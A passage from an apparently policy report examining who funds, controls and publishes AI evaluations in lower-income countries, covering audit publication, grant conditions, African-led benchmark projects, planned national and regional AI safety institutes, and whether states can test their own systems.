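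Foreign funders also have less leverage than Galdon Clavell and Magaard suggest. They write that a few institutions back most of the important AI systems in these countries, but they don't say how many of the 234 known public-sector algorithms in Latin America received foreign funding. Brazil's national AI plan has a budget of about $4.25 billion for 2024 to 2028. That is roughly $850 million a year, more than Galdon Clavell and Magaard's highest estimate for all dedicated development funding worldwide. Only Brazil can change the share of its plan that goes to oversight and governance, which is less than half of one per cent.

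Funding seems to come first, because few people will train for work that nobody pays for. But even with funding, training enough local evaluators would take years, and some legal barriers would remain.

### Who decides whether a report comes out?

Eticas has completed three audits in Latin America, but the public can read only one in full. The Inter-American Development Bank published the audit of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital system. The child-welfare report remains unpublished, as does a 2020–2021 audit of a national system that matched job seekers to vacancies. The employment audit used records on more than 25,000 people. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe what it examined but do not describe its findings in any detail.

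In the child-welfare case, the auditors saw the data under a confidentiality agreement, and the institutions that commissioned the report kept it to themselves. The auditors can't say whether anyone followed their recommendations, and they assume the system is still scoring children.

The ministry may have let the auditors in partly because the findings would stay secret. A ministry that knows the findings will be public has more reason to keep auditors out, so a strict publication rule could lead to fewer audits. A funder could reduce this risk by requiring both access and publication in the original loan agreement, before the ministry has built anything. The agreement could keep children's records confidential, give the ministry perhaps 90 days to fix urgent faults, and then let the auditors publish.

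Galdon Clavell and Magaard likewise want contracts to guarantee publication before there are any findings to suppress. EVAH comes close to this, as Wellcome promises that all findings will be free to read online and grant holders must follow their funder's open-access policy. The promise hasn't yet been tested in a difficult case, such as a trial that finds a tool harmful after its maker has cooperated with the evaluators. EVAH expected to start notifying applicants in June 2026 but doesn't appear to have published a list of winners.

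Funders can have their own reasons to dislike a bad result. In May 2026, the Gates Foundation and Anthropic announced a $200 million partnership to give health, education and other programmes in poorer countries grants, technical support and credits for Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that these services will depend on one company's model and on tests developed by that company. The Gates Foundation also helps to pay for EVAH, so it may later fund a study that criticises a service it has supported. The evaluators could publish such a study much more easily if their contract already gave them the right to do so.

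### Thirteen assessments and no reward

GIZ, the German government's development agency, has paid for a lighter kind of assessment. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas worked with GIZ's FAIR Forward programme to assess thirteen AI systems in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. GIZ was already supporting these projects, and their developers shared documents, code, data and models with the assessors.

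Many of the faults were cheap to fix because the systems were still new. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee harvests from photographs taken in the field, the assessors recommended a better balance of women and men in the training data and removing farmers' identities from the records before publication. For a Rwandan landslide warning system, they recommended adding data on population and construction, because old disaster records don't show where people have built houses since.

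Developers who followed this advice got no certificate, no advantage when a government bought software, no credit with a regulator and no easier access to funding. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't report how many recommendations the developers carried out, so it isn't known how many of the fixable faults were fixed.

GIZ could hold back part of each grant until the developers had answered every finding. There is some evidence that such pressure works. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that more than 80 per cent of researchers' publications complied with rules on free public access once funders tied enforcement to grant payments. But it is harder to check whether a team has repaired a model than whether an article is online.

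A reward could also make developers less open. They may have shared so much with the assessors because a bad finding had no consequences for them. If funding depended on a clean report, some would hide their weakest data. It would be safer to reward developers for responding well to the findings than for having few faults.

### What happens when the model changes?

Suppose a team in Nairobi wins a 12-month EVAH grant to study a tool that advises nurses. Two months after the grant ends, the developer replaces the tool's language model. The health ministry wants to know whether the new version is safe, but the researchers have moved to other jobs and the next call for proposals may be a year away.

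EVAH's budget rules leave little money to keep such a team together. Overheads, which cover general costs such as rent and accounting, can be at most 20 per cent of a project's direct costs. In a $1 million grant, that is about $167,000, and the rest has to be spent on the project itself.

A longer project has a different problem, because the developer may change the model partway through. If that happens in a two-year trial, the results may still show whether nurses follow the tool's advice, but they can't establish whether the new model's advice is sound. A permanent team could run the trial's old cases through the new model within days and tell the ministry whether the answers had changed enough to justify another trial. It would still have the scoring rules, the trained markers and a contact at the ministry.

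Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that Eticas relied on scattered funding and could not always use a consistent method, because the funding conditions varied. That makes it hard to compare its evaluations or to tell whether systems are getting safer.

Permanent support doesn't guarantee testing either. The Cape Town hub joined a network of eleven other university laboratories, but IDRC describes the hub's work as policy and governance and doesn't mention running models. Kenya's safety institute also has permanent staff but no known computing power of its own. To respond to a new model, an institute needs salaries, access to the model and a budget for unplanned tests.

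Few poorer countries pay for AI safety work themselves. Dias gives initial budgets for AI trust and safety of about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. The British AI safety institute had $65 million in 2025, and the Canadian one had $36.5 million. These budgets don't cover identical categories, but the difference is too large for definitions alone to explain.

An institution with a single big funder may hesitate to criticise that funder's projects, and it can collapse if a new government in Ottawa or London cuts aid. Several smaller grants spread that risk, although staff then spend more time on applications and reports. A sensible mixture would be long-term funding for a small core team and separate grants for large studies.

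### Whose priorities would a condition enforce?

A development bank that required independent audits would increase scrutiny of the systems it paid for. The bank could also decide which harms the auditors looked for, and the borrowing country might have less say than before.

Even the conditions that Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose would set priorities, because they want funders to pay for evaluations of a system's effects on people instead of tests of the underlying model. That would suit Orembo, who thinks safety testing neglects African harms, but not a Kenyan institute that wanted to measure how well a new model can hack. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard recognise the danger of imposing northern terms, and say that people in the regions where the systems run must build and control the capacity to evaluate.

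A funder can still shape what is studied when local organisations lead a project. IDRC, a Canadian funder, issued a call for research on AI's social and economic effects that was open only to organisations based in Africa, but IDRC set the themes. One was "Global Inequality and AI Colonialism", so African researchers could study northern power over AI, but under a heading IDRC had written. According to helloDarwin, a website that lists grants, an internal IDRC committee reviewed the shortlisted proposals.

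EVAH has gone somewhat further in involving local partners. Wellcome says it will choose tools with partners in each country and in line with local health priorities. The African Population and Health Research Center and J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, take part at every stage, including the design of evaluation frameworks. The three foundations still make the final decision on grants.

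A funder could require and pay for an independent, published evaluation but let a board in the region choose which harms to examine and who examines them. The board could include patients' groups and researchers as well as officials.

Africa's science granting councils, public bodies that distribute research money in their own countries, might run such a scheme. IDRC, Norway, the British foreign ministry and Wellcome fund an initiative to strengthen them. IDRC's *The Science Granting Councils Initiative (SGCI) in sub-Saharan Africa call for proposals* (2026) sought an organisation to set up a training and support hub for the initiative. There doesn't seem to be any published case of a council choosing AI evaluations, so it is unclear whether one would fund different tests from those a northern foundation picks.

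Councils are usually part of the state, so a council might avoid paying for an audit of its own government's welfare system. A foreign lender could demand such an audit. The lender could keep the power to require an evaluation of any system it had financed, while the board decided what the evaluation covered.

The UN is setting up a Global Fund for AI to give every country a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models. Dias thinks the fund would be most effective if evaluation were a core part of its work. Pooling money from many donors would make it harder for any one of them to dictate what gets tested, but the fund's effect on priorities would depend on who votes on the grants. If poorer countries held enough of those votes, they could pay for a test of a service like the Swahili chatbot, which EVAH's first call left out.

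## Can lower-income countries run evaluations of their own?

The planned UN fund could pay for a test of the Swahili chatbot only if someone could run the test. Several African groups already run evaluations, some of them very cheaply. But the groups with the most control tested models they had trained or adapted themselves. Governments have promised permanent testing bodies, but most of these have not started work.

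### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues looked for evaluations that concerned Africa and took place between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They searched academic databases, policy reports and public code repositories, found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. They required each project to evaluate something identifiable and to have enough public documents to answer at least two of the four questions in their PAAI framework.

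Only six of the twelve projects are evaluations that African-led teams ran themselves. Kenya's work in the 2025 joint tests counts as two of the others, and institutions in the United States and Spain led two more. The last two, Qhala's critique of HealthBench and a Rwanda-led review of published studies on AI in African universities, did not involve running any models. The table shows the six African-led evaluations, including Uhura, although OpenAI staff helped design it.

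| Project | What the team tested | Main resources | Independence, as graded by Adan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | A Hewlett Foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti | Recognising the mood of tweets in five Southern African languages | University computers and paid cloud services | High |
| Lelapa AI | Its own small language model, on six tasks | Free Microsoft credits | Partial |
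| AfroBench | Language models on 15 tasks in 64 African languages | Google and OpenAI credits | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Language models on three tests translated into 17 African languages | Five short-term sources | Partial |
| Uhura | Language models on two tests translated into six African languages | OpenAI credits | Partial |

Adan and colleagues sort the twelve into three of the arrangements described earlier. Kenya's two projects and the two foreign-led studies are extractive collaborations, in which others control the resources and most or all of the design. Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench and the two studies that ran no models are dependent innovation. Sunbird, SAfriSenti and Lelapa have constrained independence. No team that controlled only the design achieved more than partial independence, though the grading rules almost guarantee that result.

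A search of public documents misses unpublished evaluations, such as a ministry's private test of a chatbot before buying it. The twelve projects therefore show what different teams managed with different resources, but not how common each arrangement is.

### What can a small budget buy?

Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied how much recorded speech a system needs before it can transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. The team prepared the recordings, trained the models, tested them on 6,910 samples and examined the errors. This took about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems. The most expensive Google Cloud GPUs that Dias lists cost $64,000 a month, so 20 hours at that rate would cost less than $2,000. Salaries and recordings probably cost Sunbird far more than the computing.

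SAfriSenti had no outside funding. Researchers at South African universities collected more than 115,000 tweets, and native speakers volunteered to label them using a partly automated process. The team used university computers and paid Google and Amazon for extra computing, so it didn't have to convince either company that the project deserved free credits. But the work depended on volunteers, and a larger project would need many more.

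For AfroBench, Masakhane combined 22 datasets and created a public ranking of models. The project relied on credits from two companies, each with its own application and time limit. IrokoBench needed five sources: a grant from the Lacuna Fund for its data, computing credits from Oracle, model access from OpenAI, support from Google's programme for its Gemma models, and a grant from Cohere. Neither project documents any computing power for testing later models, though AfroBench has a smaller version, AfroBench-Lite, that others can run more cheaply.

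The comparison makes the smaller projects look better than they should. Sunbird and SAfriSenti needed no permission from a developer because they tested models they had trained or adapted themselves, whereas AfroBench and IrokoBench used OpenAI's credits to access models that run only on OpenAI's computers. Sunbird and SAfriSenti also measured how well a system does a task, not whether it behaves dangerously. Neither team set out to test for harm, although a speech system that gets a dose wrong can hurt a patient.

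A team could run a real safety test and stay as independent as Sunbird by choosing models that anyone can download. A university in Kampala could run Llama or Qwen on its own computers and ask it in Luganda about poisons, pregnancy or mobile-money fraud. No company could end that test by withdrawing credits. The results would help any local start-up that had built its service on the same model.

### When is hardware the obstacle?

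The Barcelona ultrasound study covered hospitals in five African countries but needed only one consumer-grade graphics card. Researchers in Spain trained a model on Spanish scans, checked it on Danish ones, and then adapted it to the African hospitals using scans from a few local patients. These hospitals supplied data from 120 patients in total, and the adapted model had an AUC above 0.98, which means it ranked images almost perfectly.

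Adan and colleagues conclude that the African institutions lacked a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation. Another, simpler explanation is that the Barcelona team had built the model, and people who build a model usually analyse how it performs. Adan and colleagues don't report whether anyone invited African researchers to take part in the analysis.

Hardware matters more when a team wants to test many models on many tasks. Dias gives the example of Stanford University's HELM, which compared 30 models in 42 scenarios. Access to the closed models cost $38,001, and running the open ones took about 19,500 GPU hours, nearly a thousand times as many as Sunbird used. Dias estimates that testing one medium-sized or large model takes at least four to eight GPUs, and that testing a very large one may take dozens.

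Few African researchers have that much equipment. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. Building data centres in Africa won't necessarily help, because their owners decide who can use them. For example, Adan and colleagues found no documented programme for giving researchers access at Cassava Technologies, an African technology company.

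### What does local control leave unsolved?

A team with its own questions and computers still can't run a closed model on those computers. Large countries have this problem too, as India found with Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities and restricted access. According to Mint's *India tests open-source AI models to gauge cyber flaws as threats escalate*, the national cybersecurity agency spent six months building a platform that uses open models to look for weaknesses in the systems of public-sector companies. The top civil servant at India's IT ministry said these models achieve about 60 per cent of Mythos's performance.

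The report doesn't explain how that figure was measured, and India could not check it properly without using Mythos. The open models are still useful, since the companies can repair any weakness these models find. But India is one of the largest markets for American AI, so a smaller country would have even less chance of persuading a developer to grant access.

A country that runs its own evaluations also can't test a model before release if the developer refuses early access. But its government can decide when to use the model in public services. For example, a health ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot until local testers have examined it, so that the testing happens before the ministry's patients use it. This gives countries without a domestic AI industry some power over products built elsewhere, as long as people don't start using the public version on their own.

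Staff and upkeep are harder problems. Dias describes how Indian evaluators adapted BBQ, an American test of social bias that doesn't cover caste. They checked the question templates by hand, then removed, changed or added some, and asked annotators whether the results made sense in India. They machine-translated the templates into seven languages, had people check the translations, and devised new measures. Only then could they run their first experiment. Somebody also has to revise the test and run it again as people's habits and the models change.

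Sunbird needs a new grant to continue, and SAfriSenti needs volunteers. According to Digital Watch, the director of the Masakhane African Language Hub said Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane works on only 50. The main reason to build a permanent institute is that it could keep its staff and tests between projects.

### Institutions that mostly don't exist yet

Governments and researchers have announced several bodies to run evaluations in lower-income countries. Kenya's safety institute already has permanent staff and has taken part in joint tests. The table shows how far some newer proposals have got.

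| Body | What exists | What is still a plan | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's AI Safety Institute | 13 safety projects under the national AI programme | The institute itself | The Indian government |
| Malaysian AI Safety Institute | A government announcement and a list of duties | Testing, which the government says the institute will do | Not stated; the institute is part of a government body |
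| ASEAN AI Safety Network | An agreed home for its secretariat | Regional training and cooperation | Not stated |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Founding members and research partners | Five projects | No funder named at the launch |
| Rwanda's regional testing service | A national AI agency | Shared testing for African countries | Not stated |

None of the five appears to have published an evaluation of a model. Some of their members have, so this has more to do with the new bodies themselves than with the skills available to them.

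India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025. It was meant to link the IT ministry with companies and research institutions across the country, but the ministry did not advertise for a director until May 2026. In October, Rudra Chaudhuri, who works for an Indian policy initiative, complained in the Hindustan Times article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* that the institute was still not running. He wrote that no Indian body was dedicated solely to testing the models released to Indian users.

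A few days later, an official from the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, said there were already 13 projects on safe and trusted AI and that more would follow once the government had formally set up the institute (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks, says IndiaAI Mission COO*). Dias is therefore premature in counting India among the countries with a safety institute. Mint's *AI governance* (2026) reports that the ministry created two other bodies in April, but one coordinates ministries and the other gives advice.

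Ayush also quotes Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, as saying that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". That is too harsh, because Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil-society group, worked with social workers, journalists and people affected by abuse to write more than 1,000 Hindi prompts about hate speech and sex-related crimes. The benchmark wasn't wholly Indian, since it built on categories from MLCommons, an international consortium. Vatsa has a stronger case if he meant that the big developers don't rely on tests designed independently in India.

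India has enough computers. The government's shared computing scheme had more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). Computing takes 44 per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's budget of about 104 billion rupees, while the initial allocation for trust and safety, which Dias puts at $2 million, is less than 0.2 per cent of that budget. India could probably build a useful institute by giving it a small share of the GPUs and hiring good people quickly.

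Malaysia has announced a national institute and will host a regional network. The institute's duties include safety assessments and red-teaming, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. But in late November 2026 the digital minister told parliament that the government was still developing the institute, as reported in Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). He also mentioned concern about children becoming emotionally dependent on AI companions, which frontier tests may miss.

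The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) will base the secretariat of its AI safety network in Kuala Lumpur. In January, the minister described the network as a platform for capacity-building, "regulatory preparedness" and safeguards, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026). He didn't mention running tests. The network could train officials and share other people's results for years without evaluating a model itself.

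The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, consists of research and civil-society organisations. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab and a centre at IIT Madras in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the Global Center on AI Governance. They planned five projects for the following year:

- benchmarks for several languages, with partners including the Collective Intelligence Project;
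- a list of gender-related harms, to help people report incidents;
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems;
- better evaluation methods, with a study of AI's effects on jobs;
- tests of whether AI health information tools meet the needs of doctors and other clinicians.

The purchasing guidance could matter most, because it would give a ministry a reason to act on the other results. At the launch, a Gates Foundation officer gave an example of what the health tests might look for. In some local languages, a woman whose waters have broken says something that translates literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot could miss the emergency. Microsoft offered infrastructure investment and data, according to Digital Watch's summary. If the network depended on Microsoft's computers, it would have some of AfroBench's problems, as well as an awkward relationship with a company whose products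 it might test.

Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva told a United Nations event in September 2026 that Rwanda's National AI Agency was ready to host shared AI testing for the region and help other African countries learn to evaluate advanced systems. According to KT Press, a Rwandan news site, he warned that most states would not be able to assess a frontier model for years, and that "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial". The article doesn't name a funder, a partner country or a starting date.

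Rwanda's proposal has one advantage over the others because it would create a place to run tests instead of another forum to discuss them. But the agency would still need access to frontier models, and the Rwandan government can't promise that on the developers' behalf.

### Would help from China change who is in control?

Southeast Asian countries are also seeking cooperation with China on AI. At a meeting in Manila in November 2026, Malaysia called for ASEAN and China to work more closely on AI rules and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said China had agreed to technology transfer and more training for Malaysia and other ASEAN countries, El Balad's *رئيس وزراء ماليزيا* reported in Arabic.

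This is Malaysia's account of the deal, and it doesn't mention safety evaluations. "Technology transfer" could mean anything from a free model to a data centre. Whether it gives Malaysia more control depends on what Malaysia could keep if relations with China worsened. Malaysian testers could keep using a model they had already downloaded, and engineers would still know how to test it, but a Chinese company could cut off computing credits as easily as an American one.

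Training can have lasting effects, but it can also pass on the trainer's priorities. A course on Chinese test methods might teach a Malaysian evaluator to look for the harms that matter to Chinese regulators, and an American course might concentrate on biological weapons. Evaluators would have more control if the course taught them to design their own tests and let them practise on models from several countries.

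A country is better off with two suppliers than one because it can compare their offers and use one supplier's computers to test the other's models. That may become harder if the suppliers demand loyalty. Chaudhuri lists the Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and the American-led Pax Silica initiative among the places where AI standards are emerging. India has joined Pax Silica and, according to Financial Express, still relies heavily on foreign models and imported chips. A country with less bargaining power than India could lose one side's help by accepting the other's.

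### National institutes, regional pooling or a guaranteed seat?

Dias recommends that each country begin with a national assessment of AI risks, involving affected communities as well as technical experts. The country would then choose what to test and how, train people, set criteria and cooperate with others. The risk assessment is a sensible first step, and it requires no GPUs. It would also give a small country something specific to ask for when it negotiates with a developer or a larger institute.

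Free software reduces the cost of the next step. Dias mentions Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and Singapore's Moonshot, which both automate parts of a test. Where testing a model is too difficult, Dias suggests that countries start by checking an organisation's procedures. This is cheaper, but a company can have excellent written procedures without having tested its chatbot in a language such as Twi.

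Countries in the same region can reduce costs further by sharing a testing centre. In a hypothetical case, ten countries want to test health chatbots. Working alone, each would spend $1 million a year on engineers, secure computers and model access, and another $100,000 on local doctors and speakers of its languages, for a combined $11 million. If a shared centre needed three times the engineering budget of a single institute, it would cost $3 million a year. The local work would still cost $1 million, bringing the total to $4 million.

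The saving comes from sharing engineers, computers and access. Local work costs the same whether countries share a centre or work alone, and a centre in Kigali that cut spending on it would have to guess what patients in Accra ask. Neighbouring countries can still share some local work if they have a language in common, such as Swahili or Hausa.

A shared centre could also offer political protection. Dias points out that the EU's AI law provoked threats of tariffs and that most developing economies are too weak to withstand such pressure, especially if they depend on aid. A developer can easily ignore one small country's request for early access, but it would risk more by refusing a group of countries that might all delay buying its product.

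When countries pool their evaluation work, the strongest member may set the agenda for the rest. In Southeast Asia that would probably be Singapore. It already has testing software, a multilingual benchmark called SEA-HELM and a regional red-teaming challenge, and it has run a pilot that matched 17 companies using AI with 16 testing specialists. In a regional network, Singapore could end up running the models while Laos translates the questions. To reduce that risk, each member could lead the work on at least one kind of harm, as Adan and colleagues propose for international joint tests.

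The third option is a guaranteed role in existing bodies. Dias cites a 2024 UN survey which found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Giving every country a seat in the Network would make it unwieldy, but countries could share regional seats. The European Union is already a member alongside France, so an African or Southeast Asian body could join without replacing Kenya or Singapore.

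A regional seat would be much more useful if the region had somewhere to run tests. Otherwise its representatives could end up only marking and analysing answers from models that other members had run, as Kenya did in its first joint test. Nsengiyumva's warning about ceremonial inclusion applies here, but even without a laboratory, a country can point out that a list of harms leaves out mobile-money fraud. If regional seats had to wait until every region had its own laboratory, today's members would go on choosing which harms to test for, possibly for years.

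The three options suit different work. A national team is the best choice for testing a welfare or health system, because it can get local records and tell a ministry to stop using the system. A regional centre makes more sense for expensive tests of models that many countries use. A small country that can afford only one of these should probably start with two or three national staff who know which systems its government is buying, and ask a regional centre or foreign institute to do the engineering.

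More institutions also mean more duplication. At the launch of the Global South network, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned that similar networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate. Some repetition is valuable because a second team can check the first team's work for mistakes. But five networks writing five general multilingual benchmarks, each asking the same busy midwives for help, would be wasteful. A shared public list of planned tests would prevent much of this at almost no cost.

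### Can a state test its own systems?

Dias argues that governments can play a vital role in evaluation because they are independent. Governments often are independent when they test a foreign company's model, but not when they test a system that belongs to one of their own ministries.

India and Malaysia both plan to place AI safety testing close to the government bodies that promote AI. Malaysia's safety institute will be part of AI Malaysia, a government body that also coordinates the use of AI across ministries. India's IT ministry, which announced the country's safety institute, also unveiled new Indian models, including EKA-1, under the national AI programme. If the institute found that EKA-1 gave dangerous answers in Hindi, it would be criticising its own ministry's project.

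Chaudhuri wants India's institute to be more than a unit inside a ministry, and compares its importance to that of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Indian Space Research Organisation. These are odd models for a safety tester, because they succeeded by building technology for the state, while the institute would have to find flaws in it. A famous scientist as director might make the institute harder to ignore, but a legal right to publish would protect its findings better.

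A regional centre is more independent of any one government, though its host country could still influence it. A country on bad terms with Rwanda might refuse to send hospital records to an agency in Kigali. Member governments might also agree to test foreign chatbots together but not the AI systems used by one another's police and welfare agencies.

Outside evaluators can examine issues that governments would rather avoid. Urvashi Aneja, founder of Digital Futures Lab, said at the network's launch that civil-society groups see AI in use closely enough to notice risks that laboratory tests miss. But outside groups may be unable to get access to a system at all, as Amnesty International found in Telangana. Adan and colleagues' framework also omits legal protection for auditors, so a team graded as highly independent could still face prosecution for embarrassing its government.

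A law could give approved outsiders the right to examine public systems and publish the results. Brazil's proposed AI law would go part of the way by letting regulators accredit professional assessors. But accreditation can also exclude people. Dias warns that very demanding standards could put local assessors out of business. A government could also refuse to accredit its critics. A regional board might be a better accreditor, because then no government could choose who audits its own systems.
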